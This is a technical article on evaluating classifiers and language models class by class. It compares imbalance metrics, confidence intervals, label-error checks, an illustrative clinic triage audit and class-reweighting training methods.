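Gini = ΣΣ |A(i) − A(j)| / (2K² × M), summed over all i and all j

The two contain the same differences. The double sum in the Gini index covers K² ordered pairs. K of these compare a class with itself and add nothing, and the rest count every pair of different classes twice. There are K(K − 1)/2 such pairs with an average gap of COBias, so the double sum equals K(K − 1) × COBias. Dividing by 2K² × M gives:

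Gini = (K − 1) × COBias / (2K × M)

For 90/90/60 this is 2 × 20 / (2 × 3 × 80) = 0.083.

COBias and the Gini index therefore rank two models the same way if the models have the same number of classes and the same balanced accuracy, so reporting both adds nothing in that case. The two metrics can disagree when balanced accuracy differs. For example, halving every class's accuracy, from 90/90/60 to 45/45/30, halves COBias to 10 points and leaves the Gini index at 0.083, so COBias improves even though the model is much worse.

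COBias and the Gini index can rank real results in opposite orders. On the news articles, where Llama-2-13B recognized only 19% of technology articles, COBias is 42 points and the Gini index is 0.21. On a five-class task about drug interactions, Llama-2-70B had class accuracies of 0%, 87%, 3%, 4% and 20%, which give a COBias of 38 points and a Gini index of 0.67. The news result is therefore slightly more uneven than the drug result by COBias but far less uneven by the Gini index. The Gini index seems to describe the difference better here, since accuracy was 20% or lower on four of the five drug classes.

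COBias can also get worse when a model improves. If the class accuracies are 100/0/0/0 and the second class rises to 100%, COBias goes up from 50 points to 67, because four pairs of classes, rather than three, now differ by 100 points. The Gini index falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

Neither metric is much use for finding a single failed class among many. If one class is at 0% and the other K − 1 classes share the same accuracy, the Gini index is exactly 1/K, whatever that accuracy is. With 1,000 classes and the other 999 at 80%, the Gini index is 0.001, COBias is 0.16 points and the standard deviation is 2.5 points. CLIP's Gini index on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, was only 0.18, although CLIP got every image in its worst class wrong and 99% of those in its best class right.

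The Gini paper treats values above 0.4 as strong imbalance, a threshold it borrows from research on how evenly China distributes health resources. There is no obvious reason this threshold should suit class accuracies. By that standard, the model that missed 81% of technology articles has only a weak imbalance.

### How many weak classes to average

The mean accuracy of the worst k classes depends less on a single class than worst-class accuracy does, but the choice of k can change which model looks better. For example, a model with class accuracies of 100%, 70% and 70% has a higher worst-class accuracy than one with 90%, 90% and 60% (70% against 60%), but a lower mean over its worst two classes (70% against 75%).

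Shao and colleagues, who introduced this metric for CLIP, reported it for several values of k on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The mean accuracy of the worst five classes was 0% with the bare class name, with "A photo of a" and with the average over many templates. With k = 50, "A photo of a" did better than the averaged templates (13.3% against 12.0%), but with k = 100 the averaged templates were slightly ahead. Because the ranking can change with k, a tester with many classes should publish results for at least two values of k, and preferably a plot of all the class accuracies in ascending order, from which readers can work out the result for any k.

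CVaR (conditional value at risk) over classes is the same figure expressed as an error, taken over the worst fraction of classes instead of a fixed number of them. The name comes from finance, where it means the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. In *Class-Attribute Priors*, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had far fewer training images than others. Its balanced error, the mean of the error rates for each class, was 62%. The mean error on the worst fifth of the classes was 97%, so the other 80 classes must have averaged about 53%.

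They also report a quantile error, which is the error of the class one fifth of the way down a list ordered from worst to best, and was 93% here. This figure changes little if a few classes have unreliable measurements, but it would stay at 93% even if the error of all 19 worse classes fell to 94%.

Some papers use the name CVaR for a different quantity. Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Weighted Classification*, define the tail as a fraction of the examples, like the worst-subpopulation measure of Li, Namkoong and Xia, so a class can't fill more of it than its frequency allows. If p(i) is the share of examples in class i and R(i) its error, then:

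label CVaR = the largest possible Σ w(i) × R(i), with weights w(i) that add up to 1 and w(i) ≤ p(i)/α

Suppose 90/90/60 is a triage model and the class with 60% accuracy is emergencies, which make up 2% of messages. With α = 20%, emergencies fill only a tenth of the tail, so label CVaR is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13%. If every class counts equally, the worst third of the classes has an error of 40%. Xu and colleagues also describe a version in which each class has its own α. Setting these values in proportion to the class frequencies removes the disadvantage of rare classes. A paper that reports CVaR has to state which version it uses.

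The geometric mean, the Kth root of the product of the K class accuracies, doesn't require choosing k and gives extra weight to low values. It is 78.6% for the first model and 78.8% for the second, so it ranks them the same way as worst-class accuracy, but by only 0.2 points. It also drops to zero if any class is at 0%, so CLIP with bare class names would score zero on ImageNet because of ten classes out of 1,000.

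### Why class accuracy needs precision beside it

A model can raise its accuracy on a class simply by choosing that class more often, but its precision on that class then usually falls. Here is one confusion matrix that the 90/90/60 model could have, with 100 messages in each class:

| True class | Self-care | Schedule visit | Emergency | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
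| Schedule visit | 10 | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Emergency | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Times the model gives the label | 140 | 100 | 60 | |
| Precision | 64% | 90% | 100% | |

Self-care is one of the two best classes by class accuracy, but 40 of the 140 messages that the model labels as self-care are emergencies.

F1 combines accuracy and precision, so it hides the difference between these two classes. The model labels 40 emergency messages as self-care, but F1 is 2 × 90 / (140 + 100) = 75% for self-care and 2 × 60 / (60 + 100) = 75% for emergencies.

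*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on a language model that sorted texts into four classes with F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.75. The fallback class, "Descriptive", had the highest class accuracy (82%) and the lowest precision (59%) because the model used it too often. Its F1 score was only the second lowest, 0.009 above that of "Credit-sharing".

Macro-F1, the average of these scores, has a further problem. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that papers use the name for two different formulas. One calculates F1 for each class and takes the mean. The other takes the mean precision and the mean class accuracy and combines those two numbers:

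2 × mean precision × mean class accuracy / (mean precision + mean class accuracy)

The two formulas for macro F1 can give results that differ by up to 0.5. The gap is large for the logistic regression in Basu and colleagues' triage test, which raised an alarm on nearly every message. Its precision was 9% on hazards and 97% on harmless messages, and its class accuracies were almost exactly the reverse. Both F1 scores are under 17%, and their mean is 16.5%. The other formula, which averages precision and accuracy across the classes before combining them, gives 53%, because the high precision on harmless messages and the high accuracy on hazards raise the two averages.

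### What label frequencies can show

The bias ratio from *MultiSoc-4D* is the simplest check for an overused label. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests language models on detecting money laundering, calls it the over-prediction ratio and adds a second way to calculate it:

over-prediction ratio = p(i) / n(i) = class accuracy / precision

The second form holds whenever the model gets at least one example right. In the matrix above, the ratio is 1.4 for self-care and 0.6 for emergencies. For Llama-2-13B on the news articles, it is 1.77 for Business (2,129 predicted, 1,204 actual) and 0.20 for Tech.

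A ratio below 1 is also an upper limit on class accuracy, so it is useful when the tester has a good estimate of how common a class is but hasn't checked individual answers. Across the whole Bengali collection, the language models marked 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in the human reference, a ratio of about 0.2.

*MultiSoc-4D* reports that the models missed 79% of hateful comments. This figure appears to come from these two frequencies rather than from matching individual comments. If so, it is a minimum, provided that the reference is right for the whole collection, because any comment the models wrongly marked as hateful would make the true figure higher.

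Precision and label frequencies both depend on the mix of classes in the test, unlike class accuracy. Suppose the triage model goes into use in a clinic where 1,000 messages contain 580 for self-care, 400 that need a visit and 20 emergencies. It now gives the self-care label 570 times, and 522 of these are right:

| | Test with equal classes | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on emergencies | 60% | 60% |
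| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 89% |
| Precision of self-care | 64% | 92% |
| Over-prediction ratio of self-care | 1.40 | 0.98 |
| Macro-F1 (mean of class F1 scores) | 80% | 85% |

The same model still labels 8 of the 20 emergency patients as self-care, but self-care no longer looks overused. The ratio for emergencies is still 0.6, so a tester has to check the ratio for rare labels as well as common ones.

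*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows how to estimate precision for a new mix of classes. The tester multiplies the class accuracy by the expected share of the class, then divides by the share of new inputs to which the model gives that label. For self-care this is 0.90 × 0.58 / 0.57 = 92%. The calculation needs an estimate of the class frequencies but no new labels, and it assumes that the messages within each class stay the same. Old precision figures alone don't allow the reverse calculation, so class accuracies are worth publishing even when users care mostly about precision.

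### Finding where the lost examples go

In a confusion matrix, the largest wrong entry in the weakest class's row shows which wrong answer the model chose most often for that class. For technology articles, it was Business.

The next step is to compare that entry with its opposite, the number of examples misclassified in the other direction. Llama-2-13B labelled 822 technology articles Business but only 8 business articles Tech. If the model couldn't tell the two subjects apart, it would make errors in both directions, so this imbalance points to a preference for Business. In the triage matrix, 10 self-care messages are labelled schedule visit and 10 schedule visit messages are labelled self-care, which looks like ordinary overlap. But 40 emergencies are labelled self-care, while no self-care messages are labelled emergency.

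The tester then reads down the column of the label that receives most of the errors. Business was also the most common wrong answer for World (126 of 193 errors) and Sports (14 of 23). The model therefore overused Business generally, and technology articles were affected most, probably because many of them are about companies. If only one class's errors had gone mostly to Business, the tester would look for a problem with that pair of classes.

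A class's accuracy and precision together often give the same information as the full confusion matrix. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains an image classifier with 90 pictures of trucks and 400 of each of the other classes. The classifier rarely answers "truck" but is usually right when it does, so trucks have low accuracy and high precision. It labels most of the missed trucks "automobile", a class with high accuracy and only middling precision. If both figures are low for a class, the model is mistaking that class for others and others for it.

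The matrix should show row percentages as well as counts. In the clinic above, the model labelled 8 emergencies as self-care and 58 self-care messages as schedule visit. The first error has a much smaller count, but it affects 40% of emergencies, while the second affects 10% of self-care messages. Counts also matter for a small class, because 40% could mean 8 messages out of 20 or 2 out of 5.

### What to publish

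The choice of metric can decide which system wins. Opitz re-examined a 2017 competition in which 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. These are three of the eight best, with worst-class accuracy and COBias calculated from his figures:

| System | Official rank | Class accuracies | Balanced accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | COBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 (tied) | 87.8 / 51.4 / 65.2 | 68.1% | 51.4% | 24.3 points |
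| E | 5 | 69.8 / 64.0 / 66.8 | 66.9% | 64.0% | 3.9 points |
| H | 8 | 65.3 / 63.6 / 64.5 | 64.5% | 63.6% | 1.1 points |

Among the eight, B ties for the best balanced accuracy, E has the best worst-class accuracy and H has the best COBias. E is a better choice than H because it is more accurate on every class. E's balanced accuracy is 1.2 points lower than B's, but its worst-class accuracy is 12.6 points higher. E also has the highest average accuracy of the eight, so most users would probably be better off with E.

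All eight systems were weakest on the same class. When Opitz ranked all 37 systems by accuracy on that class, the ranking barely correlated with the ranking under any other metric (a rank correlation of 0.14 at most). Readers who saw only the official scores could not have told which systems handled that class well.

A single number can't describe both how accurate a model is and how its errors are spread, and no summary of class accuracies shows which wrong labels the model chooses. Opitz suggests publishing average and balanced accuracy together, along with the accuracy on every class when there are few classes. For long lists, *DRAGON* (2026), a system that assigns topics to software projects, is a good example to follow. It lists the topics with the lowest recall among those with at least ten test cases, and names the topics that most often appear in their place. For example, "computer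 vision" was among the system's top five suggestions for only 9% of the 44 projects that had that topic. "Digital image processing" appeared for 52% of them, which suggests that the two topics overlap and that the topic list causes part of the failure.

| Number of classes | Summary figures | Figures for single classes | Where the errors go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average, balanced and worst-class accuracy | Accuracy, precision and number of test examples for each class | The full confusion matrix, with counts |
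| 30 | The same, plus the mean of the worst 3 classes | The same for all 30, sorted by accuracy | The most common wrong label for each class; the full matrix in an appendix |
| 1,000 | Average and balanced accuracy, the mean of the worst 50 and worst 100 classes, and the number of classes below 50% | The same for the 20 weakest classes, plus a plot of all class accuracies in order | The most common wrong label for those 20, and the 20 most frequent confusions overall; all counts in a data file |

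Researchers can report COBias or the Gini index beside these figures if they need to compare their results with earlier work. Every summary figure also needs a formula, but fewer than a quarter of the 42 competition reports that Opitz checked gave one. With the counts, readers can recalculate all of these metrics and work out confidence intervals, without which a low accuracy on a class with few examples is hard to interpret.

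## How can a tester tell a weak class from noise in the test?

Low accuracy on one class can come from chance, from wrong reference labels or from the model itself. To rule out chance, a tester needs either a confidence interval adjusted for the number of classes or a retest on new examples of that class. To rule out wrong labels, the tester needs people with the right expertise to relabel the examples without seeing the model's answers.

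### Why the lowest of many scores is too low

Suppose a test has 50 classes with 20 examples each, and the model's true accuracy is 80% on every class. The number of errors in a class then follows a binomial distribution:

P(x errors) = C(20, x) × 0.2^x × 0.8^(20 − x)

C(20, x) is the number of ways to choose x of 20 examples. F(x) is the probability that a class has at most x errors. The classes share no examples, so the probability that none of the 50 has more than x errors is F(x)^50.

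| x | Class accuracy with x errors | F(x) | F(x)^50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 91.3% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 65% | 96.8% | 19.5% |
| 8 | 60% | 99.0% | 60.6% |
| 9 | 55% | 99.7% | 87.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.9% | 97.2% |

If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 50 classes and the test has 20 examples per class, the worst class will have 8.3 errors on average. This is the sum of 1 − F(x)^50 over x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where F(x) is the probability that a given class has at most x errors. The lowest observed accuracy is therefore 1 − 8.3/20 = 58% on average. It would be about 71% with 100 examples per class and 75% with 400. With 1,000 classes and 50 examples each, as in ImageNet's usual test set, it would be about 60%. ResNet-50's 16% on its worst ImageNet class is far too low for chance to explain.

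The lowest observed accuracy can be biased downward even when the classes differ in true accuracy. It can't be higher than the observed accuracy of the truly weakest class, which on average equals that class's true accuracy. So the lowest observed accuracy is, on average, at or below the true minimum.

Noise can also make the wrong class look weakest. If one of the 50 classes has a true accuracy of 60% and the rest 80%, the weak class scores below all the others in only 36% of tests with 20 examples per class, but in 97% of tests with 100 per class.

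### An interval for each class

The textbook 95% interval for a class accuracy A measured on n examples is A ± 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n). It is unreliable for small classes. If a model gets 20 out of 20 examples right, the interval has zero width, which would mean the tester was certain that the model never fails on that class. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods in simulations with 15 to 100 examples and also chose Wilson intervals for right-or-wrong data. He warns against using bootstrap intervals, which resample the test's own examples, on tests with fewer than 100 examples. His software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15.

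The limits of the Wilson interval are:

(A + z²/(2n) ± z × √(A(1 − A)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is based directly on the binomial distribution. If a model gets 12 of 20 examples right, the lower limit is the true accuracy at which the probability of 12 or more right answers is 2.5%. The upper limit is the true accuracy at which the probability of 12 or fewer is 2.5%.

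| Interval for 12 right out of 20 | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 95% | 39% | 78% |
| Exact, 95% | 36% | 81% |
| Exact, corrected for 50 classes | 24% | 90% |

The correction in the last row matters when a tester searches many classes for a weak one. If every class has a true accuracy of 80%, a given class has only a 3% chance of scoring 12 or lower, but at least one of 50 classes does so in 80% of tests. The ordinary Wilson interval for such a class lies entirely below 80%, so a tester relying on it would wrongly conclude that the class is weak.

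Šidák's correction raises the confidence level of each interval to 0.95^(1/K), which gives a 95% probability that all K intervals contain the true accuracies. For 50 classes, the level is 99.9%. Arawjo recommends this correction for comparing several models on the same questions. The correction assumes independent errors, which suits classes better than models because each class is tested on different examples. But at 99.9%, the Wilson interval is too narrow for 20 examples. In the case above, 12% of tests would still have at least one interval entirely below 80%, so the exact interval is safer.

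Small classes need wider confidence intervals than large ones. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) points out that a single margin for all groups has to be wide enough for the smallest, which makes it too wide to be useful for the rest. The class with the lowest score may also be the one with the least data. If a model gets 3 of 6 examples right in one class and 120 of 200 in another, the Wilson intervals are 19–81% and 53–67%. The first class has the lower score, but only the second is clearly below 80%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) therefore separately identifies the groups with the lowest estimate, the lowest upper limit and the lowest lower limit.

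### Measuring the suspect class on other examples

A tester can also split each class's examples at random into two halves, find the lowest-scoring class on the first half, and measure that class on the second. Because the second half played no part in the choice, its score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen class, and an ordinary 95% interval is enough without widening. Li and colleagues use a similar split for subpopulations. They use one part of the data to estimate how the error depends on attributes such as age, and the other part to calculate the worst case.

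The chosen class may not be the weakest one, so its score on the second half is on average at or above the true minimum. The lowest class score on the full test is on average at or below the true minimum. Reporting both scores gives a rough idea of where the true minimum lies.

Splitting the test in half leaves each step with only half the data. With 20 examples per class, each step has 10, which is too few either to choose the weakest class or to measure its error. If the tester can get more examples, it is better to use the whole test to find the one or two lowest-scoring classes and then collect new examples of those.

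### Pooling information across classes

A hierarchical model assumes that the true class accuracies are themselves spread around a common mean, and moves each observed accuracy towards that mean. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use this standard form:

pooled estimate = g × observed accuracy + (1 − g) × predicted accuracy, with g = s² / (s² + d)

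In the simplest version, the predicted accuracy for every class is the mean over all classes. The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the class's observed accuracy, with weight g, and that mean, with weight 1 − g. The weight g is s²/(s² + d), where s² is the variance of the true accuracies between classes and d is the variance that comes from having few examples. With 20 examples per class and an accuracy around 80%, d is 0.8 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.008, or 80 squared percentage points. If the observed accuracies have a variance of 105, s² is about 105 − 80 = 25, and g is 25/105 = 0.24. A class observed at 60% gets a pooled estimate of 0.24 × 60 + 0.76 × 80 = 75%. With 200 examples per class and the same s², g would be 0.76 and the estimate 65%.

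If the observed accuracies vary no more than d predicts, the test contains no evidence that the classes differ in accuracy.

Pooling is risky for finding a single failed class, though. With g = 0.24, a class with no right answers out of 20 would get an estimate of 61%, yet a model with that accuracy would almost never miss all 20. The formula assumes the true accuracies follow a bell curve, which makes a class far below the others very unlikely. Such methods also tend to have a different goal. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) aims to minimize the average squared error over all groups, which can be small even when the estimate for one unusual group is badly wrong.

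The gain from pooling may also be modest. Kawano and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy on 34 types of benchmark task from about 27 graded answers each. When they estimated each type separately, the typical error was 8.2 points, and pooling alone barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and grouped the tasks by benchmark. A tester who has older models' results on the same examples could do the same, but should also publish the unpooled counts.

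### How many examples a class needs

For a 95% interval of about ± h around an accuracy A, a class needs roughly n = 3.84 × A(1 − A) / h² examples:

| True class accuracy | ± 10 points | ± 5 points | ± 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 |

With Šidák's correction, the same precision on 50 classes at once requires 2.8 times as many examples per class. Zhou and Li's 26 emergencies give a margin of error of about 15 points at an accuracy of 80%, without any correction. A tester needs fewer examples to detect a large failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 3 of Basu and colleagues' 165 hazards, and the Wilson interval for its accuracy is 0.6% to 5.2%.

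A class with no observed errors still has an uncertain error rate. If the true rate is e, the probability of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)^n. That probability is 5% when e is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. By this "rule of three", 20 right answers out of 20 show only that the error rate is probably below 15%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 right answers out of 300. A bound that holds for 50 classes at once uses 7 instead of 3.

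### Faulty reference labels

More examples don't help if their labels are wrong. Let w be the share of a class's examples with a wrong reference label, A the model's accuracy on the rest, and b the rate at which the model gives the same wrong label as the reference. Then:

measured class accuracy = (1 − w) × A + w × b

With w = 20% and A = 90%, a model that never repeats the faulty labels scores 72%. A model that has learned to repeat half of them scores 82%, although it is no better at the task.

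Kisel and colleagues measured the size of this problem in ImageNet. Their annotators relabelled all 31,250 test images of 625 classes. They marked every ImageNet object they saw, whereas the original labels name only one per image. The study left out most wild animals because non-experts can't label them reliably. To help the annotators remember the long list of classes, the software showed them a model's 20 most likely labels for each image, which may have influenced their choices.

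The researchers found that 38% of the images show objects from several classes and 4.3% show no object from any class. In a further 9.5%, the original label isn't among the new ones. Some classes also overlap almost completely, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "notebook computer" and "laptop", or "breastplate" and "cuirass". A model that calls all such images "sunglasses" scores zero accuracy on "sunglass". The researchers therefore accept either name for these pairs, under both the old and the new labels.

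| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% | +10.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 70.6% | +8.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 72.6% | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 84.1% | 87.1% | +3.0 |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 |

Part of the rise comes from more lenient scoring. An answer counts as right if it matches any of the image's new labels, and every answer counts as right on the 4.3% of images without a valid label. The differences between models are more informative, because the same rules apply to all of them. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, did not improve. On images with a single new label that contradicts the original, it was right 27% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, so it had probably learned some of the original labelling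 habits.

The new labels also had errors. In a second round, annotators rechecked the images whose original label was not among the new ones. Where GPT-4o had given a valid answer that disagreed with the new labels, they adopted its answer or added it to the labels about half the time. These were the hardest images, so the new labels' error rate over the whole set is probably much lower.

### Model failure or annotation failure

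Four classes from the weasel family, which an expert had relabelled, show both kinds of failure in the same model. These are GPT-4o's class accuracies:

| Class | Original labels (50 images each) | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weasel | 46% | 100% (26 images) |
| Mink | 94% | 95% (40 images) |
| Polecat | 10% | 18% (28 images) |
| Domestic ferret | 92% | 100% (65 images) |

More than half of the original "weasel" images show other animals, and GPT-4o is no longer weak on that class when scored against the expert's labels. It still recognized only 5 of 28 polecats (18%, with a Wilson interval of 8% to 36%). The largest SigLIP 2 model was right on 79% of the same images, so they contain enough information to recognize a polecat, and the low score reflects a weakness in GPT-4o.

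A tester can make the same distinction for any weak class:

1. Take all the examples with that reference label, right and wrong, or a random sample of both. Add examples that the model assigned to the class but the reference did not.
2. Have two experts label them independently, without the old label or the model's answer, and let them choose "several fit" or "none fits".
3. Settle disagreements, then recalculate the class accuracy for the model and for a second model.

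If accuracy recovers with the experts' new labels, the old labels were wrong. If it stays low and the experts agree with each other, the model is weak on that class. If the experts often disagree, the class definitions or the inputs need work before anyone can measure the model.

Checking labels only where the model erred biases the result, because a corrected label can then turn an error into a right answer but never a right answer into an error. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In *LR-Robot*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models classify 417 finance papers and found that they tended to fail on the same ones. The researchers attributed this to ambiguous abstracts but didn't relabel the papers to check. In Cohn and colleagues' maths transcripts, models agreed because they shared a bias. Shared errors are a good place to start looking for faulty labels,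 but the experts should decide whether a label is wrong.

### Prompts, option orders and repeated runs

Language models add variation of their own. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which arises when a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises because the test contains one set of questions and not another. For n examples with m runs each:

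(standard error)² = (V + W/m) / n

Let q be the probability that the model gets a particular example right. V is the variance of q between examples, and W is the average of q(1 − q). Suppose a model always gets 40% of a class right, always gets 20% wrong and has an even chance of getting each of the rest right. Its accuracy is 60%, V is 0.14 and W is 0.10. With 20 examples, the standard error is 11.0 points after one run, 8.9 after five and at least 8.4 however many runs there are. With 40 examples, it is 7.7 points after one run, so adding 20 examples reduces it more than any number of repeat runs would.

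The two kinds of noise are easy to confuse in a published result. Kisel and colleagues ran GPT-4o 31 times on the same 625 images, with its randomness setting at zero, and reported an accuracy of 74.7% ± 0.2. That margin covers only the variation between runs on those images. For new images of the same kind, the margin would be about ± 3.4 points.

Changing a prompt's wording can affect results far more than rerunning the same prompt. When Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether a paper develops or compares a pricing model, it gave the same answer in all three runs for 94% of papers. Adding rules for borderline cases to the prompt raised its accuracy from 65% to 83%, an effect that rerunning the original prompt could not have revealed. A developer who has settled on a prompt should report the class accuracy for that prompt and separately report the range across other reasonable wordings.

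The same applies to option orders. Twenty messages tested in four rotations each still count as 20 messages, not 80, when calculating the interval. Hanna and Feng account for this by resampling whole questions, keeping all the rotations of a question together.

A tester who audits class by class could also easily miss a weak class by sending its examples together. With ten images per request, GPT-4o scored 75.8% on the original ImageNet labels when each request mixed the classes and 86.0% when all ten images came from the same class. It often gave every image in a request the same label.

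### A small audit from start to finish

Suppose a clinic wants at least 80% accuracy on each of the four triage classes. The numbers below are made up.

1. **Fix the rules.** The tester writes down the model version, the prompt, the definitions of the classes and the 80% target, and decides to count unreadable answers as errors.

2. **Draw the sample at random.** Messages that staff happened to flag won't do. Kawano and colleagues simulated a sample of chatbot replies in which those that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear. The bias persisted however large the sample was, and the 95% intervals missed the truth far more than 5% of the time. Two clinicians label random messages, without the model's answers, until each class has 60. If emergencies make up 2% of messages, this takes about 3,000, so labelling is the main expense.

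3. **Run the model.** The tester sends one message per request, uses the clinic's real prompt and repeats the test with the labels in each of the four rotations.

4. **Screen the classes.** With four classes, Šidák's correction raises the level of each interval to 98.7% (z = 2.49). At 60 examples per class, the Wilson interval is adequate.

| Class | Right out of 60 | Accuracy | Corrected interval |
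|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 54 | 90% | 76–96% |
| Schedule-visit | 51 | 85% | 70–93% |
| Urgent-clinician-review | 39 | 65% | 49–78% |
| Emergency-referral | 48 | 80% | 65–90% |

5. **Check the labels.** Two other clinicians relabel the 60 urgent messages and those that the model wrongly called urgent. They move 5 of the model's 21 errors and 1 of its 39 right answers to other classes, and add none. Accuracy is now 38 out of 54, or 70%. The clinic clarifies the definition of "urgent" before going on.

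6. **Measure again.** The clinicians label new random messages under the clarified definition until they have 150 urgent ones. The model gets 102 right with the clinic's usual label order, which is 68%, with an ordinary Wilson interval of 60% to 75%. With the other three orders it gets between 99 and 105 right.

7. **Publish.** The clinic can now state: "On 150 randomly drawn urgent messages that we did not use to select this class, the model chose the right label for 102 (68%; 95% interval 60–75%). This is below our target of 80%. Changing the order of the labels moved the result between 66% and 70%. We chose this class for a second test because it scored lowest of four in a first test with 60 messages per class."

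The clinic can't claim that "urgent" is the model's weakest class. The interval for emergencies extends down to 65%, so the model's true accuracy on them could be just as low. The clinic would have to test the model on more emergencies to find out.

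## How can training be aimed at the weakest class?

A developer can aim training at the weakest class by weighting each class in the training loss and raising the weights of the classes with the highest error as training goes on. On small image classifiers under attack, three methods of this kind raised accuracy on the worst class by 8 to 14 points in the papers that introduced them, while average accuracy fell by less than 3 points. The gains differ a lot between training runs and laboratories, and it is unclear how far they carry over to language models.

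### A contest between the model and the class weights

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all training examples. Write L(k, θ) for the average loss on the examples of class k. The minimax objective is:

minimize over θ: the largest L(k, θ) over all classes k

A program that followed this literally would train on the worst class alone and switch whenever another class became worse. Training on a weighted sum is smoother. Because the largest class loss is also the largest weighted average of the class losses, the objective can take this form:

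minimize over θ: the largest Σ w(k) × L(k, θ) over all weights w

The weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. Training is now a contest between two players, one who adjusts the model to make the weighted loss small and one who adjusts the weights to make it large. A standard rule for adjusting the weights, Hedge, multiplies each one by an exponential of the class's error R(k) and then rescales them all:

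new w(k) = w(k) × exp(η × R(k)) / Σ w(j) × exp(η × R(j)), summed over all classes j

The step size η sets how fast the weights move. Here is one update for the tumour classifier, with equal starting weights and η = 2:

| Class | Error | Old weight | exp(2 × error) | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10% | 0.333 | 1.221 | 0.407 | 0.26 |
| Benign | 10% | 0.333 | 1.221 | 0.407 | 0.26 |
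| Malignant | 40% | 0.333 | 2.226 | 0.742 | 0.48 |

The model then trains with malignant tumours counting for almost half the loss. Suppose this changes the errors to 14%, 14% and 25%. The next update gives weights of 0.23, 0.23 and 0.53. If the errors then settle at 18% for every class, each weight grows by the same factor and rescaling undoes the growth, so the weights stop changing.

Fixing the class weights in advance is simpler, but good weights are hard to choose. Developers often give rarer classes more weight. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) points out that some rare classes overlap heavily while others are easy to separate, so weights based on class size alone may do little for the overlapping ones. The paper's method instead trains a network for one set of class frequencies, moves those frequencies towards the least favourable ones, and repeats.

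Choosing weights by hand is also hard. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, raised the weight of one weak CIFAR-10 class from 0.05 to 0.15 and divided the rest evenly among the other nine. Robust accuracy on the worst class rose by 23.1%, while average robust accuracy fell by only 0.09%. When they raised the weight to 0.25, both accuracies fell, probably because another class had become the weakest.

### Weights that follow noise

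The update uses measured error rates, which can be wrong. If a class has a true error rate of 20% and the developer measures it on 20 images, the measurement is typically off by about 9 points. Measuring on the same 20 images after every epoch (one pass through the training data) repeats much of the same mistake. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 epochs, a class whose error rate is always measured 10 points too high ends up with e^(0.1 × 0.10 × 100) = 2.7 times the weight it should have. The smallest classes are the most likely to end up with too much or too little weight this way.

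Faulty labels have a similar effect. They raise a class's measured error, so the class keeps gaining weight over classes with clean labels, and training pushes the model to reproduce the labelling mistakes. Relabelling a sample of the weakest class before training is a precaution that takes little work.

The noise is greatest when the developer updates the weights after every single example, as Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, do. Their method, class focused online learning (CFOL), draws a class k with probability p(k), picks a random training image from it and trains on that image. It then estimates the losses of all classes from this one image:

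estimated loss = observed loss / p(k) for the class drawn, and 0 for every other class

The estimate is right on average, because a class with probability p(k) contributes p(k) × loss / p(k). But if p(k) were 0.001, a single loss of 1 would count as 1,000 and could throw the weights off completely. Pethick and colleagues prevent this by mixing the learned probabilities q(k) with equal ones:

p(k) = ½ × 1/K + ½ × q(k)

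With ten classes, p(k) is then at least 0.05, so no single loss counts as more than 20. The mixture also draws half of the training examples evenly from all classes, which protects average performance. The printed algorithm subtracts the estimated loss from a class's score, which would make hard classes rarer, but the paper's text and its plot of the learned probabilities show that hard classes should become more frequent.

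### Models that already fit their training data

Class weights can't improve a model that already labels every training example correctly. If every class error is zero, their weighted average is zero for any choice of weights, and no other model can have a lower average. The Hedge update multiplies each weight by exp(η × 0) = 1, so the weights don't change. The model may still miss 40% of malignant tumours in new images, because it has memorized the training images of that class without learning what they have in common.

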